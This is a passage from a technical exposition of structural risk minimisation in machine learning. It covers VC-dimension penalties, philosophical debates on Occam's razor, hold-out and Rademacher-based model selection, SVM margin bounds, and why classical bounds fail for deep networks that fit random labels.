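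Local estimation fits a separate model for each new digit, mainly to the training examples near it, and a parameter b sets the width of the neighbourhood. The nearest-neighbour method is a simple case, in which the local model is a constant label and the user fixes the size of the neighbourhood. Vapnik extends the guaranteed risk to cover all widths at once, so SRM can choose b along with the class. A narrower neighbourhood is easier to fit but contains fewer examples, which raises the penalty.

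Bottou recalls in *Locally Regularized Learning Systems* that the local method beat all previous systems on this benchmark but was quite slow. Three months later, his colleague Patrice Simard reached 2.5% error with tangent distances, a way of comparing images that discounts small shifts and rotations. That method succeeded because it uses knowledge about handwriting, which no general formula for capacity contains.

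The differences in the table are not all reliable. If each method had been tested on a separate set of about 2,000 digits, chance would typically shift the difference between two error rates near 5% by about 0.7 points. The drop from 5.1% to 4.1% is about one and a half times that, and the drop from 5.1% to 3.3% is nearly three times. The gap between 4.1% and 3.95% amounts to three test digits. Knowing how often the methods erred on the same digits would allow a sharper comparison, but Vapnik does not report this.

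He also gives no guaranteed risk for any of these networks. With 9,709 examples and δ = 0.05, the ordinary penalty for a class of VC dimension 10 would be 9.6 percentage points, nearly twice the baseline's error, and a network that recognises digits surely has a far higher VC dimension than 10. The results are evidence that limiting capacity improves accuracy, but they don't support using the numerical bound to decide how much to limit it.

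### What makes a structure good

Guyon and colleagues propose that in a good structure, moving to a smaller class should reduce the VC dimension while raising the training error as little as possible. They work out this criterion for linear classifiers trained to minimise the mean squared error.

Setting any one weight to zero reduces the VC dimension by one, but the increase in training error depends on the weight. After a change of coordinates that makes the inputs uncorrelated, setting a weight θᵢ to zero raises the mean squared error by λᵢθᵢ², where λᵢ is the average squared value of the corresponding input. If two weights are both 0.5, removing the one on an input with λ = 4 raises the error by 1.0, while removing the one on an input with λ = 0.02 raises it by 0.005. Statisticians call a structure that drops inputs with small λ before those with large λ principal component analysis.

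Weight decay has a similar but more gradual effect. It multiplies each weight by λᵢ/(λᵢ + γ), so with γ = 0.1 the weight on the strong input shrinks to 98% of its size and the weight on the weak input shrinks to 17%.

An input that varies little can still decide the label, though, and dropping it early is then a mistake. Guyon and colleagues concede that the theory provides only a few guidelines for choosing a structure, and that a good structure reflects the designer's prior knowledge. If the training error stays high through the early classes and drops only when the penalty has become large, that is a practical sign that the structure is badly ordered.

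### Why the structure has to come first

The designer's prior knowledge must not include the training data. Suppose the labels of 1,000 examples are coin tosses, so every model has a true error of 50%. A user looks at the data, finds a complicated curve that separates the two labels perfectly, and declares a structure whose smallest class contains only that curve. The training error is zero, and the margin for a single model with m = 1,000 and δ = 0.05 is 4.3 points, so the user reports a guaranteed risk of 4.3% for a curve whose true error is 50%.

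Philosophers call this the subfamily problem. Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober raised it in 1994 about a different rule for choosing between models, and Sterkenburg applies it to SRM. The objection is that for any data there is some structure under which SRM selects the perfect fit and sacrifices nothing for simplicity. Sterkenburg answers that the guarantee concerns what will probably happen when the user draws a sample after fixing the structure. If someone names a curve before a thousand coin tosses, it has a 1 in 2^1000 chance of matching them all. A curve drawn through the tosses afterwards is certain to match, and the bound does not apply to it. For the same reason, SRM supports choosing a straight line over a quadratic curve that fits equally well only if the user's structure, fixed beforehand, puts lines first.

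Milder versions of the mistake are easy to make. Guyon and colleagues compute the principal components from the training images, so their classes depend on the sample. To keep the bound valid, a user can compute the components from other images, which need no labels. Pruning the least important weights from a trained network makes the classes depend on the labels as well as the inputs.

Pruning after training can still give a valid bound if the user lists all the possible results in advance. Take a linear classifier with 256 weights, of which 50 will survive. There are about e^124 ways to choose the 50, and each choice defines a class of VC dimension 50. Dividing δ equally among these classes adds about 124 to the sum under the square root. With m = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the penalty rises from 18.8 points for one class fixed in advance to 21.8 points. The extra three points account for using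 the data to choose which weights to keep. In the coin-toss example the user never listed the alternatives, so the corresponding increase cannot be calculated.

### Lines first, then quadratic curves

A structure chosen before seeing the data can still suit the problem poorly. Sterkenburg gives an example with points in the plane. One user runs ERM on all quadratic curves, while another runs SRM with two classes, the straight lines and then all the quadratic curves, each with weight 1/2.

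Lines have VC dimension 3. A quadratic curve is the set of points where

a + bx + cy + dx² + exy + fy² = 0

which is a flat boundary in the five coordinates x, y, x², xy and y². By the n + 1 rule for flat boundaries, quadratic curves therefore have VC dimension 6. (Sterkenburg prints 4 and 5 for the two classes, which does not affect his argument.) Under the square root in the penalty, before the division by m, stand:

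- ERM on quadratic curves: 6(ln(2m/6) + 1) + ln(1/δ)
- SRM, if it returns a line: 3(ln(2m/3) + 1) + ln(1/δ) + ln 2
- SRM, if it returns a curve that is not a line: 6(ln(2m/6) + 1) + ln(1/δ) + ln 2

With m = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the penalties are 20.9, 16.2 and 21.1 points. SRM improves the bound by almost five points if lines are good enough and worsens it by less than a fifth of a point if they are not. Sterkenburg's comparison with a hundred classes showed the same asymmetry on a larger scale.

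The asymmetry is a good reason to split up the quadratic curves, but not a reason to start with lines. Discs, which label the points inside a circle 1, also have VC dimension 3, and their boundaries are quadratic curves. A structure of discs followed by all quadratic curves has exactly the same penalties as the one that starts with lines, so the formula gives no reason to prefer either. If the true boundary is a circle, a user who starts with discs gets a penalty of 16.2 points and one who starts with lines gets 21.1.

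Someone who cannot decide could use three classes (lines, discs and all quadratic curves) with weight 1/3 each. Lines and discs do not contain each other, but the union bound does not need nested classes. The penalties are 16.3 points for a line or a disc and 21.2 for any other quadratic curve. Hedging this way adds little to the penalty, but it covers only the alternatives the user thought of.

### No structure covers every possibility

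When there are infinitely many possible inputs, every structure leaves out some labelling. Each class in the structure has finite VC dimension, so it cannot shatter a set with one more point than that dimension, and at least one labelling of the set matches no model in the class. We can choose such a set for each class, using new points each time, and combine the missing labellings. The combined labelling disagrees with every model in every class somewhere, so it belongs to none of the classes.

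When polynomial classifiers on a line are ordered by degree, even a very simple labelling can be missing from every class. A polynomial of degree n changes sign at most n times, so none can label every even whole number 1 and every odd one 0. A user who expects this pattern would add a class containing only that labelling and find it at once.

SRM therefore has no guarantee that holds for all labellings at once, a result known as a no-free-lunch theorem. Its guarantee always depends on the structure, and choosing a structure means assuming where good models are likely to be. Sterkenburg concludes that the theory cannot justify any particular way of dividing up the models, not even the natural ordering of polynomials by degree.

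### Does SRM justify Occam's razor?

SRM looks like a mathematical version of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simpler explanation, other things being equal. It also covers the usual case in which other things are not equal, because the penalty sets how much worse a simple model may fit before a complex one is chosen. But if the guarantee depends on the chosen structure, it is unclear whether the mathematics supports a preference for simplicity or only restates the user's assumption.

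Bargagli Stoffi, Cevolani and Gnecco (2022), in *Simple Models in Complex Worlds*, ask when SRM finds the right class. They compare a simple class with a complex one, neither containing the other. In a "simple world" a model from the simple class generates the data, with some noise, and in a "complex world" a model from the complex class does. They calculate how many examples are enough for each rule to return a model from the right class with probability at least 1 − δ.

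ERM can choose the wrong class when the right class's best model looks worse than it is and the wrong class's best model looks better than it is. To guard against this, the difference in true error between the two classes must exceed the sum of their penalties. SRM adds each class's penalty to its score. This cancels the advantage that the wrong class can gain by chance but counts the right class's penalty twice, so the difference must exceed twice that penalty. This requirement is weaker than ERM's if the right class is the simpler of the two, and stronger if it is the more complex.

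The table applies their conditions to classes of VC dimension 10 and 50 whose lowest true errors differ by 0.2, with δ = 0.05.

| | Examples for ERM | Examples for SRM |
|---|---|---|
| Simple world | 22,200 | 9,000 |
| Complex world | 22,200 | 42,700 |

Bargagli Stoffi and colleagues conclude that the razor can both help and hamper learning. In a complex world, they write, a preference for simple models "provably slows down" the learning process. Sterkenburg suspects that this claims too much, and he has a point. The sample sizes in the table are enough to guarantee success, but either rule may succeed with far fewer examples, so the table does not show how the rules actually perform. Bargagli Stoffi and colleagues acknowledge this and note that both rules find the right class given enough data. Their analysis leaves out nested classes, which SRM normally uses.

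Finding the right class also differs from SRM's aim, which is low true error. With only a few noisy examples and a slightly curved true boundary, a straight line may well classify new points better than a high-degree polynomial that fits the noise, even though the line comes from the wrong class.

The philosopher John Norton takes a more radical view, which Sterkenburg discusses. Norton holds that only background facts about the subject justify an inductive inference, and that talk of simplicity merely stands in for them. For fitting curves he names three such facts: how errors arise in the data, which way of describing the curves suits the domain, and which families of curves correspond to the more probable processes and should therefore come first. The example of lines and discs supports him on the order of the families, because the lucky user differs from the unlucky one by a fact about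 the boundary, not by simplicity.

Sterkenburg replies that a method can be worth using even if we don't assume the world is simple. He argues that one should aim to have SRM's guarantees for a rich class of models, and that this requires trading fit for simplicity, so one should make that trade. He cites the statistician Peter Grünwald's remark that a strategy is neither true nor false, only "clever" or "stupid". Preferring simple models on small samples can be clever even if a very complex process generates the data. The guaranteed risk holds whether the world is simple or complex, and the user can tell from it when the chosen structure has turned out badly.

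The reply answers the charge of circularity but does not refute much of Norton's position. It supports having some structure and penalising its larger classes, but the user still needs facts about the domain to choose between lines and discs.

Researchers also dispute whether "simplicity" is the right word. An earlier paper by Sterkenburg, from 2025, recounts the computer scientist Judea Pearl's 1978 observation that the bounds depend on how many hypotheses a class contains, so an equally large class of complicated hypotheses would get identical results. Vapnik wrote in 1998 that Occam's razor was misleading if it means choosing the explanation with the fewest parameters, and that statistical theory should perhaps discard it. Sterkenburg accepts that the theory does not address the simplicity of an individual model. He defends VC dimension as a measure of the simplicity of a class because,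 unlike the length of a formula, it does not change when the same models are described in another language.

### Can another method get the same guarantees?

The premise that the guarantees require trading fit for simplicity can be tested more directly. Sterkenburg admits that his results do not fully establish it, because his theorem is about ERM and does not settle whether the premise holds for methods such as cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on one part of the data and tests on the rest.

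Hold-out selection, which splits the data only once, is easier to analyse. In *Automatic Pattern Recognition*, Devroye (1988) studied choosing a classification rule by its error on a separate test sequence, and proved distribution-free bounds on how much worse the chosen rule can be than the best candidate.

The four classes of the previous section have VC dimensions from 10 to 1,000. With the same 10,000 examples, a user can run ERM in each class on 8,000 and return the model with the lowest error on the other 2,000. The four models are trained without the held-out examples, so the union bound for finite classes applies and gives a margin of 3.6 percentage points for all four. If the model from the class with d = 1,000 gets 5% of the held-out examples wrong, its true error is at most 8.6% with probability at least 95%, whereas the SRM bound for that class is never below 63.2%.

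Hold-out selection also has an oracle inequality. With probability at least 95%, for every class, the true error of the returned model is at most that of the best model in the class, plus twice the class's penalty at 8,000 examples, plus 7.6 points for the selection. If the best model with d = 50 has a true error of 13%, this bound is 62%, compared with 50.6% for SRM. SRM has the better bound before the data are collected because it trains on all the examples, but hold-out selection gives a much tighter bound on the error of the model it returns.

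The selection step has no penalty for capacity, so the premise is false if taken literally. When the sequence is infinite, however, the user must divide δ unequally among the candidates, which slightly favours early classes. This preference depends on a class's position in the sequence, not its VC dimension. With weights of 6/(π²k²) and 2,000 held-out examples, the margin is 3.2 percentage points for the first class and 5.8 for the hundredth.

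Sterkenburg anticipates something like this for cross-validation. He suggests that if it performed much as SRM does, one could still defend the weaker principle of proceeding "as if" one were trading fit for simplicity. Hold-out selection fits that description, because a rich class is not chosen when its better fit to the training examples does not carry over to the held-out ones.

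## Measuring capacity from the data

SRM with the VC penalty tends to choose classes that are too simple. Kearns, Mansour and colleagues (1997) illustrate this in *An Experimental and Theoretical Comparison of Model Selection Methods* with a problem whose inputs are numbers between 0 and 1. The correct label alternates between 0 and 1 over 100 equal intervals, and noise flips 20% of the training labels. Class d contains the rules whose label changes at most d times from left to right. Its VC dimension is about d, and the correct rule first appears at d = 99.

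With 2,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the penalty for d = 99 is 48 points. The best rule in that class gets a little under 20% of the examples wrong, so its error plus penalty is around 65%. A rule that gives every input the same label gets about 50% wrong and has a penalty of only a few points. SRM therefore returns a constant label, although each interval contains about 20 examples, enough to detect the pattern despite the noise. By the same formula, SRM needs between 4,000 and 5,000 examples to select the right class.

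Koltchinskii, in *Rademacher Penalties and Structural Risk Minimization*, gives several reasons why the VC bound is too large, and their effects add up. The bound holds for every distribution, so it is loose for most of them. Its constants are not the best possible. For many classes, including some neural networks, nobody knows the exact VC dimension, so the user has to substitute an upper bound. One can instead measure capacity on the sample, or measure the error directly without using capacity.

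### Effective capacity

The weight-decay formula from the previous section suggests a way to count weights by how much they matter. Decay of strength γ multiplies each weight by λᵢ/(λᵢ + γ), where λᵢ is, up to a factor of 2, the curvature of the squared error along that weight. Guyon and colleagues add up these factors and call the total the capacity of the classifier:

effective capacity = Σ λᵢ/(λᵢ + γ)

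Each weight adds between 0 and 1 to the capacity, nearly 1 if weight decay barely shrinks it and nearly 0 if decay suppresses it. In the earlier example, the strong and weak inputs together give a capacity of 1.14 instead of 2.

They tested the idea on 1,200 black-and-white images of handwritten digits, each 16 by 16 pixels, using half for training and half for testing. A linear classifier for these images has 257 weights, one per pixel plus a constant. They also tried second-order units, which take products of pairs of pixels as additional inputs and raise the number of weights to 66,049. The table shows the test error in percent.

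| Smoothing of the input | Weight decay | Linear | Second-order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any amount | Almost none | 12.7 | 3.3 |
| None | Best γ | 6.3 | 1.5 |
| Light | Best γ | 5.0 | 0.8 |
| Medium | Best γ | 4.5 | 1.2 |
| Heavy | Best γ | 4.3 | 1.3 |

At the best γ, the linear classifier without smoothing had an effective capacity of about a third of its 257 weights. The best second-order classifier had a capacity of only 196, which explains how 600 images could be enough to train it. Most usefully for SRM, the guaranteed risk that Guyon and colleagues calculated from the effective capacity was lowest at the same γ as the test error.

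With 600 test images, halving the error from 12.7% to 6.3% means 38 fewer mistakes, which is convincing, but the difference between 1.5% and 0.8% is only about four images. The levels of smoothing were compared on these same test images, so the best figures are slightly optimistic.

The guaranteed risk was too large to be a useful estimate of the test error. For a capacity of 86 and 600 examples, the ordinary penalty is 73 points, more than ten times the test error, and Guyon and colleagues rescaled the curve to fit it into their figure. The theory also does not justify the substitution, because shrinking the weights of a linear classifier leaves its VC dimension unchanged, and because the λᵢ come from the training images, so the classes depend on the data. Guyon and colleagues add that the formula is valid only when the values of λ are widely spread.

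They checked the formula against a measurement. The method, which they credit to Vapnik, Levin and Le Cun, splits the training data in two and searches for the classifier whose error rates on the two parts differ most. A class with more capacity allows a larger difference, and a theoretical curve converts the difference into a VC dimension. The measured VC dimensions agreed well with the formula.

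### Margins and support vector machines

The support vector machine (SVM) controls capacity through the margin, the width of the empty strip around a boundary that separates the two labels. If one flat boundary separates the training data, many others usually do too, and the SVM chooses the one with the largest margin. For labels y = +1 and y = −1 and a boundary w·x + b = 0, w and b can be scaled so that the nearest examples on either side have outputs w·x + b of exactly +1 and −1. The strip is then 2/‖w‖ wide, so training minimises ‖w‖² while keeping y(w·x + b) ≥ 1 for every example. The examples on the edges of the strip are the support vectors, and they alone determine the boundary.

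This is the norm cap from the previous section with an added constraint that fixes the size of the outputs, so the cap can no longer be met just by rescaling the weights.

SVMs usually draw their flat boundary in a much larger space than that of the inputs. A kernel makes this practical by computing the necessary products between pairs of examples. For images of 256 pixels, one common kernel works with every product of four pixels, which gives 183,181,376 coordinates and, as Burges proves, a VC dimension one higher. With the Gaussian kernel, also common, the VC dimension is infinite. SVMs with either kernel can still classify new examples very well, which Burges calls a "striking conundrum".

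The margin offers a way out. Burges considers classifiers that label only the points inside a ball of diameter D and outside a strip of width at least M. All other points count as correct. In n dimensions, the VC dimension of this class is at most

min(D²/M² rounded up, n) + 1

With D = 20 and M = 2 the limit is 101, even in a space of 183 million dimensions.

The proof is short when the number of points is even. Suppose the class shatters N points. For any labelling with equally many +1s and −1s, some direction u of length 1 and some offset b satisfy yᵢ(u·xᵢ + b) ≥ M/2 for every point. Adding up these N inequalities cancels b and gives N·M/2 ≤ ‖Σ yᵢxᵢ‖. Because the points lie in a ball of radius D/2 and the signs largely cancel, the average of ‖Σ yᵢxᵢ‖² over all such labellings is at most N²(D/2)²/(N − 1). Squaring the first inequality and combining it with the second gives N − 1 ≤ D²/M²,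 regardless of the number of dimensions.

If SRM orders boundaries by margin, the structure depends on the data. A list of caps fixed in advance solved this problem for the norm of a network, because the norm depends only on the network. The margin depends on both the boundary and the sample, so we can't tell which boundaries have a margin of 2 before seeing the examples. A new example may also fall inside the strip, where the theorem's classifiers would leave it unlabelled and count no error, but an SVM has to label it. Burges points out that giving every such point the same label, or counting them all as errors, makes the VC dimension higher than the theorem allows. He concludes that the original SRM argument for SVMs is flawed.

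Shawe-Taylor, Bartlett and colleagues (1998), in *Structural risk minimization over data-dependent hierarchies*, extended SRM to structures chosen in response to the data. Any such extension must show that a boundary with a wide margin on one sample will probably have a wide margin on most points in another. *Machine Learning with Data Dependent Hypothesis Classes* later proved that SRM over such structures is consistent.

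The repaired bounds are valid, but they are much larger. Bartlett and colleagues quote a version in which K is the number of training examples that the boundary misclassifies or leaves too close. With probability at least 1 − δ,

true error ≤ K/m + 27.18·√( [ (D²/M²)(ln² m + 84) + ln(4/δ) ] / m )

A user can accept a few more errors in K to get a wider margin, the same trade that SRM makes between classes. But for D²/M² = 100, the square-root term exceeds 100% until m reaches about 28 million. The flawed argument, with a VC dimension of 101, would have brought the penalty below 100% at about 280 examples. *PAC-Bayes & Margins*, from 2002, reduced the number of examples needed by a factor of log² m and cut a constant of 1,000 to 9 or 18.

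A loose bound can still be useful for choosing between models. Burges trained SVMs with Gaussian kernels on 10,000 images of digits and tested them on 60,000. For each of several kernel widths, he computed D²/M² and put it into the VC bound. The bound was about a hundred times the test error. But for the detectors of the digits 2 to 9, the squared width that minimised the bound was always lower than the one that minimised the test error, by no more than a factor of two. The result for the digit 1 was inconclusive.

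He compared this with a tighter bound, under which the expected error is at most the expected share of training examples that are support vectors. Removing any other example does not move the boundary, so only a support vector can become an error when it is left out of training. The tighter bound had no minimum over the widths he tried, so it did not help him choose one. For model selection, the shape of a bound matters more than its size, and no theorem guarantees that a loose bound has the right shape.

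### Fitting random labels

Koltchinskii measures capacity by how well a class can fit noise. Give every training example a random sign rᵢ, +1 or −1 with equal probability. The Rademacher penalty of a class, named after the mathematician Hans Rademacher, is

R = the largest value of | (1/m)·Σ rᵢ·errᵢ | over all models in the class

where errᵢ is 1 if the model misclassifies example i and 0 otherwise. The signs divide the sample at random into two groups, and R measures how far some model's errors can be concentrated in one of them. A single model's errors fall about evenly on both groups, so its R is close to zero.

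ERM can compute R. In Lozano, in *Model selection using Rademacher Penalization*, the recipe is:

1. Flip each training label with probability 1/2, which makes the new labels coin tosses.
2. Find the model with the fewest errors on the new labels.
3. Find the model with the fewest errors on the opposite labels.
4. Compute the expression above for both models and take the larger value.

Apart from a small fluctuation, the result is 1/2 minus the lowest training error that the class achieves on random labels. In the notation used here, Koltchinskii's theorem then gives a valid penalty for all classes at once:

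penalty(k) = 2Rₖ + √( 13.5·ln(1/(w(k)δ)) / m )

If the best model in the d = 1,000 class from the earlier table gets 35% of random labels wrong, then R is 0.15. With m = 10,000, δ = 0.05 and weight 1/4, the penalty is 30 + 7.7 = 37.7 points, compared with 63.2 from the VC formula. If the inputs lay close to a few directions, the class would fit random labels less well and the penalty would fall further, whether or not the user knew why. A class that fits random labels perfectly, as large neural networks can, has R = 1/2 and a penalty above 100 points.

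Bartlett and colleagues simplify the computation by flipping all the labels in the first half of the sample and running ERM once on the whole sample. If the lowest training error on this altered sample is e, the largest possible gap between a model's error rates on the two halves is 1 − 2e, which serves as the penalty. For example, if e is 40%, the penalty is 20 percentage points. Vapnik, Levin and Le Cun measured the same gap, but used it to estimate a VC dimension. For class k, the bound on the expected error of the selected model adds 4.70/√m and 4.59·√(ln k/m), which are 4.7 and 5.4 points for the fourth class at m = 10,000. Averaging over many random splits reduces them to 2.8 and 3.5 points, but requires one ERM run per split.

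Computing the penalty requires finding the best fit to purely random labels, a problem that is intractable for many classes when labels are noisy. In ordinary SRM, the guaranteed risk still holds if training misses the minimum. Here, if training misses the best model on the random labels, the penalty is too small and the guarantee is lost. Bartlett and colleagues identify one exception, for algorithms that fall short only because they search a fixed part of the class. That part can be treated as the class, and the theorem applies to it.

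The intervals problem avoids this difficulty because an exact algorithm finds the minimum in nearly linear time. Lozano ran it with 50 to 2,000 examples and 20% noise, averaging ten trials at each size. He compared the Rademacher penalty with Vapnik's rule (in the trimmed form that Kearns and colleagues used) and with holding out 10% of the data. The Rademacher rule had lower error than Vapnik's up to about 1,300 examples, and after that they were almost equal. It matched hold-out selection up to about 900 examples and was better beyond that. With 1,000 examples, the Rademacher rule's score was lowest near the correct 100 label changes, while Vapnik's rule selected a simpler class.

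Lozano's rule adds R to the training error, whereas the theorem requires 2R plus the term for the failure probability. The experiment therefore shows that R varies across classes in a way that works well as a penalty, but it does not test the penalty that the theorem guarantees.

### Held-out data as a rival

A set of held-out examples fits into the same framework. Bartlett and colleagues start from any estimate of a trained model's true error that rarely falls far below it. The penalty for class k is this estimate minus the training error, plus a small term that grows with k. Let v be the number of held-out examples. The score of class k, training error plus penalty, is then simply

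held-out error + √( ln k / v )

Hold-out selection is a form of SRM in which the penalty is the observed overfitting. It needs neither the VC dimension nor a second search on random labels, but it uses data that could have gone into training.

Kearns and colleagues tested whether that is a good exchange. On the intervals problem they could compute every model's true error exactly, because they had chosen the correct rule themselves. They trained a model for each class with exact ERM and compared three methods of choosing the class. Below, t is a model's training error.

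- Vapnik's guaranteed risk, in the low-error form. Because the logarithm made the rule uncompetitive, they dropped it and scored each class by t + (d/m)·(1 + √(1 + t·m/d)).
- Minimum description length, which picks the rule that gives the shortest description of the training labels. The score is H(t) + H(d/m), where H(p) = −p·log₂ p − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p). The second term is the number of bits per example needed to say where the rule changes its label, and the first is the number needed to list its mistakes.
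- Hold-out selection, training on 90% of the examples and testing on the other 10%.

With 20% noise, which of the three methods was best depended on the sample size. Description length had the lowest error below about 1,000 examples, and the guaranteed risk had the lowest from there to about 2,500. Beyond that, all three had similar error, with hold-out selection slightly worse.

The complexity that each method chose explains the pattern. Guaranteed risk minimisation chose fewer than 100 label changes on small samples and reached 100 at about 1,500 examples. Description length chose far more than 100, because it selected a rule that reproduced every noisy label. With 2,000 examples, such a rule needs about 676 changes and scores H(0) + H(0.338) = 0.92. The correct rule scores H(0.2) + H(0.05) = 1.01, and the method selects the lower score. With 4,000 examples the scores are 0.91 and 0.89,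 so it selects the correct rule. At 40% noise, description length was still overfitting with 15,000 examples.

Kearns and colleagues tried changing the size of the penalty. When they halved the penalty in the guaranteed risk, the rule did better on small samples, but it overfitted on larger ones and took longer to recover than the description-length rule had. Making the description-length penalty heavier had the opposite effect. Hold-out selection was never the best of the three, but it always performed nearly as well as the better of the other two.

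They proved a general version of this result. With high probability, the error of hold-out selection on m examples is at most that of any reasonable rival method trained on 90% of them, plus a term of order √(ln m / v). The guarantee is weak if the rival's error falls sharply between 0.9m and m examples. This happens for some classes, and holding out a tenth of the data can then leave too few examples for training to reach the drop.

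Kearns and colleagues also proved a limit on every rule that scores a class using only its training error and d/m. Two problems with the same sample size illustrate the limit. In one, the correct label is constant and the data are noisy. Allowing more label changes steadily reduces the training error but raises the true error, so the best choice is d = 0. In the other, the inputs are bit strings, and the correct label indicates whether the number of 1s among the first m/2 bits is odd. Class d contains the rules that apply this test to a subset of the first d bits. Any wrong subset gives the correct label on only half of the inputs, so the training error stays high until d = m/2, where it drops to zero.

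A rule that succeeds on the bit problem must accept a very complex class because that class has zero training error. On the noisy problem, an equally complex class also has zero training error, and simple classes have training error at least as high as on the bit problem, so the same rule must overfit. (The proof adjusts the noisy problem slightly to make the comparison exact.) Hold-out selection succeeds on both problems because it tests models on new examples, where the complex model fails only on the noisy problem.

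Kearns and colleagues concede that the bit problem is unlike most real ones and that both problems have to be tuned to the sample size. The theorem also does not cover Rademacher penalties, because they depend on the inputs and not only on d/m. But it does rule out a universal formula of the kind Vapnik proposed, whatever the constants.

In practice, people often use cross-validation, which rotates the held-out part and averages the results. Kearns and colleagues could not prove their general results for this method because the test sets are no longer independent. *Distribution-free Deviation Bounds of Learning via Model Selection with Cross-validation Risk Estimation* has since derived bounds for model selection by cross-validation, but these use the VC dimension and so again rely on a worst-case measure of capacity.

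### Letting the data set the weights

Rademacher penalties and held-out examples replace the VC dimension, but the user still has to divide the failure probability among the classes beforehand. The 2025 paper *A Novel Data-Dependent Learning Paradigm for Large Hypothesis Classes* criticises this requirement because SRM may return a simple, inaccurate model if the good models are in a class with a tiny share, even when that class would be easy to learn on the actual distribution.

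The paper constructs a sequence of classes with VC dimensions 1, 2, 3 and so on. It proves that for every sample size m there is a distribution on which SRM has a true error of 50%, no better than random guessing, even if its penalty uses the class's complexity on that distribution. The alternative learner's error shrinks roughly like (ln m)/√m.

How much this matters depends on the weights. They must sum to at most 1, so the term ln(1/w(k))/m eventually makes the penalty vacuous as k grows. With 1,000 examples and weights of 2^(−k), the term reaches 1 at about the 1,440th class. With weights of 6/(π²k²), it reaches 1 only at a class whose number has 218 digits, so a user with a countable list and slowly falling weights will rarely notice the problem. The objection is stronger when the classes form a continuum, such as one class for every possible margin. SRM then needs a grid of values fixed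 in advance, and the best class may fall between two grid points.

The proposed learner replaces the weights with a count. Two classes are equivalent on a sample if they produce the same labellings of it, and τ(m) is the largest number of non-equivalent classes on any m points. This is the growth function again, applied to classes instead of models. For every class in the collection, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's true error is at most the lowest true error in the class plus a term of order

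√( [ (d + ln τ(2m))·ln² m + ln(1/δ) ] / m )

The count τ is the same for all classes, so classes late in the sequence are not at a disadvantage. A sharper version of the theorem replaces d with the complexity of the class on typical samples.

The method resembles hold-out selection repeated many times. The learner trains on a subset of the training data with a procedure designed for one class, then tests the resulting predictor on the remaining examples. It repeats this for other subsets and other classes, and returns the predictor with the lowest bound. A class that is simple on the data needs only a small subset. There are fewer small subsets than large ones, so each can have a larger share of the failure probability. The weight of a class therefore depends on how many examples the learner needed for it.

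The user still has to choose how to group the models into classes, and the bound is useful only if τ grows slowly. If every model forms its own class, d is zero but τ equals the number of labellings that the whole collection can produce, and the method reduces to ERM over the whole collection. If all the models form one class, τ is 1 and d is the VC dimension of the whole collection. The bound also contains a factor of ln² m and unspecified constants, so it gives no numerical value to compare with a guaranteed risk. The search runs over subsets of the training data, and the number of subsets doubles with each additional example.

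## Why the classical penalty fails on deep networks

Deep networks usually have more weights than training examples, and the VC penalty then exceeds 100 points however well the network fits. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, give figures for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 55,000 training images of 784 pixels each. A network's VC dimension is typically at least its number of weights. A first hidden layer of 72 units has 784 × 72 = 56,448 weights, which is more than the number of images and enough to make a distribution-free bound vacuous. The penalty in Vapnik's formula reaches 100 points at only about 27 hidden units.

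Dziugaite and Roy then trained much larger networks to separate digits 0 to 4 from digits 5 to 9. The table shows some of their results. The bounds on the VC dimension come from a formula that grows like L·W·log W for a network with L layers and W weights.

| Hidden layers | Weights | Upper limit on VC dimension | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 300 units | 326,000 | 26 million | 0.0% | 1.5% |
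| 1 of 600 units | 471,000 | 26 million | 0.1% | 1.8% |
| 3 of 600 units | 1,193,000 | 121 million | 0.0% | 1.3% |
| 2 of 1,200 units | 2,384,000 | 187 million | 0.0% | 1.5% |
| 1 of 600 units, random labels | 472,000 | 26 million | 0.7% | 50.8% |

The true VC dimensions may be well below these limits, but that would not help. Once d reaches 2m, here 110,000, the class can label some set of 2m points in all 2^(2m) ways, and Vapnik's inequality gives every such network a penalty of √(2·ln 2), or 118 percentage points. More data would help only slowly. Even if the VC dimension of the smallest network in the table were no more than its 326,000 weights, the low-error form of the penalty, which suits a network with no training errors, would need about 96 million images to guarantee an error below 10%.

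SRM over networks ordered by size, the first of Vapnik's three structures, would therefore reject all the networks in the table. A network with one hidden unit is little more than a linear classifier of the 784 pixels, and its penalty is already about 29 points. SRM would choose a network with only a few hidden units, although the networks it rejects misclassify fewer than 2% of new digits. A user can confirm that with the 10,000 test images, which give an upper bound on the true error only about half a point above the test error.

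### Training on random labels

The network in the last row of the table has one hidden layer of 600 units and fitted more than 99% of its training labels, although those labels were coin tosses. This is evidence against blaming the penalty's failure on loose constants, and against the hope that training reaches only a small part of the class.

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, had run this test on a larger scale. They used photographs from CIFAR10, which has 50,000 training images in ten categories, and ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million in a thousand categories. They replaced every training label with a random one and trained standard architectures with the same settings they had used for the true labels. They trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on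 a small batch of examples. The table gives the percentage of CIFAR10 images that the networks classified correctly when trained without weight decay or other explicit regularisation.

| Network | Weights | True labels: test | Random labels: training | Random labels: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 85.8 | 100.0 | 9.8 |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 76.1 | 99.8 | 9.9 |
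| Fully connected, 3 hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.4 | 100.0 | 10.5 |
| Fully connected, 1 hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.5 | 99.3 | 10.6 |

On the true labels, each network also fitted at least 99.8% of the training images. Random labels are unrelated to the images, so test accuracy with them is at chance. An ImageNet network fitted 95.2% of more than a million random labels. Fitting random labels took only a small constant factor longer than fitting true ones, and the networks could also fit images of pure noise. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only a share of the labels, the networks still fitted all the labels, and test error rose steadily with the share randomised.

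They also proved that a network with two layers and 2m + n weights can produce any labelling of m inputs with n coordinates each. For the 50,000 cropped CIFAR10 images, with 2,352 values each, that comes to 102,352 weights. All four networks in the table have more than ten times as many.

SRM must give a network with no training errors and a true error of 90% a penalty of at least 90 points, or the network's guaranteed risk would be lower than its true error. If the penalty depends only on the class, the same 90 points apply to the network trained on the true labels, whose error on new images is about 14%. Better constants cannot avoid this, because both networks belong to the same class and a valid penalty has to cover both. The argument also applies to any penalty that ignores the labels, such as the Rademacher penalty or one based on uniform stability, which measures how much the result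 of training can change when one example changes.

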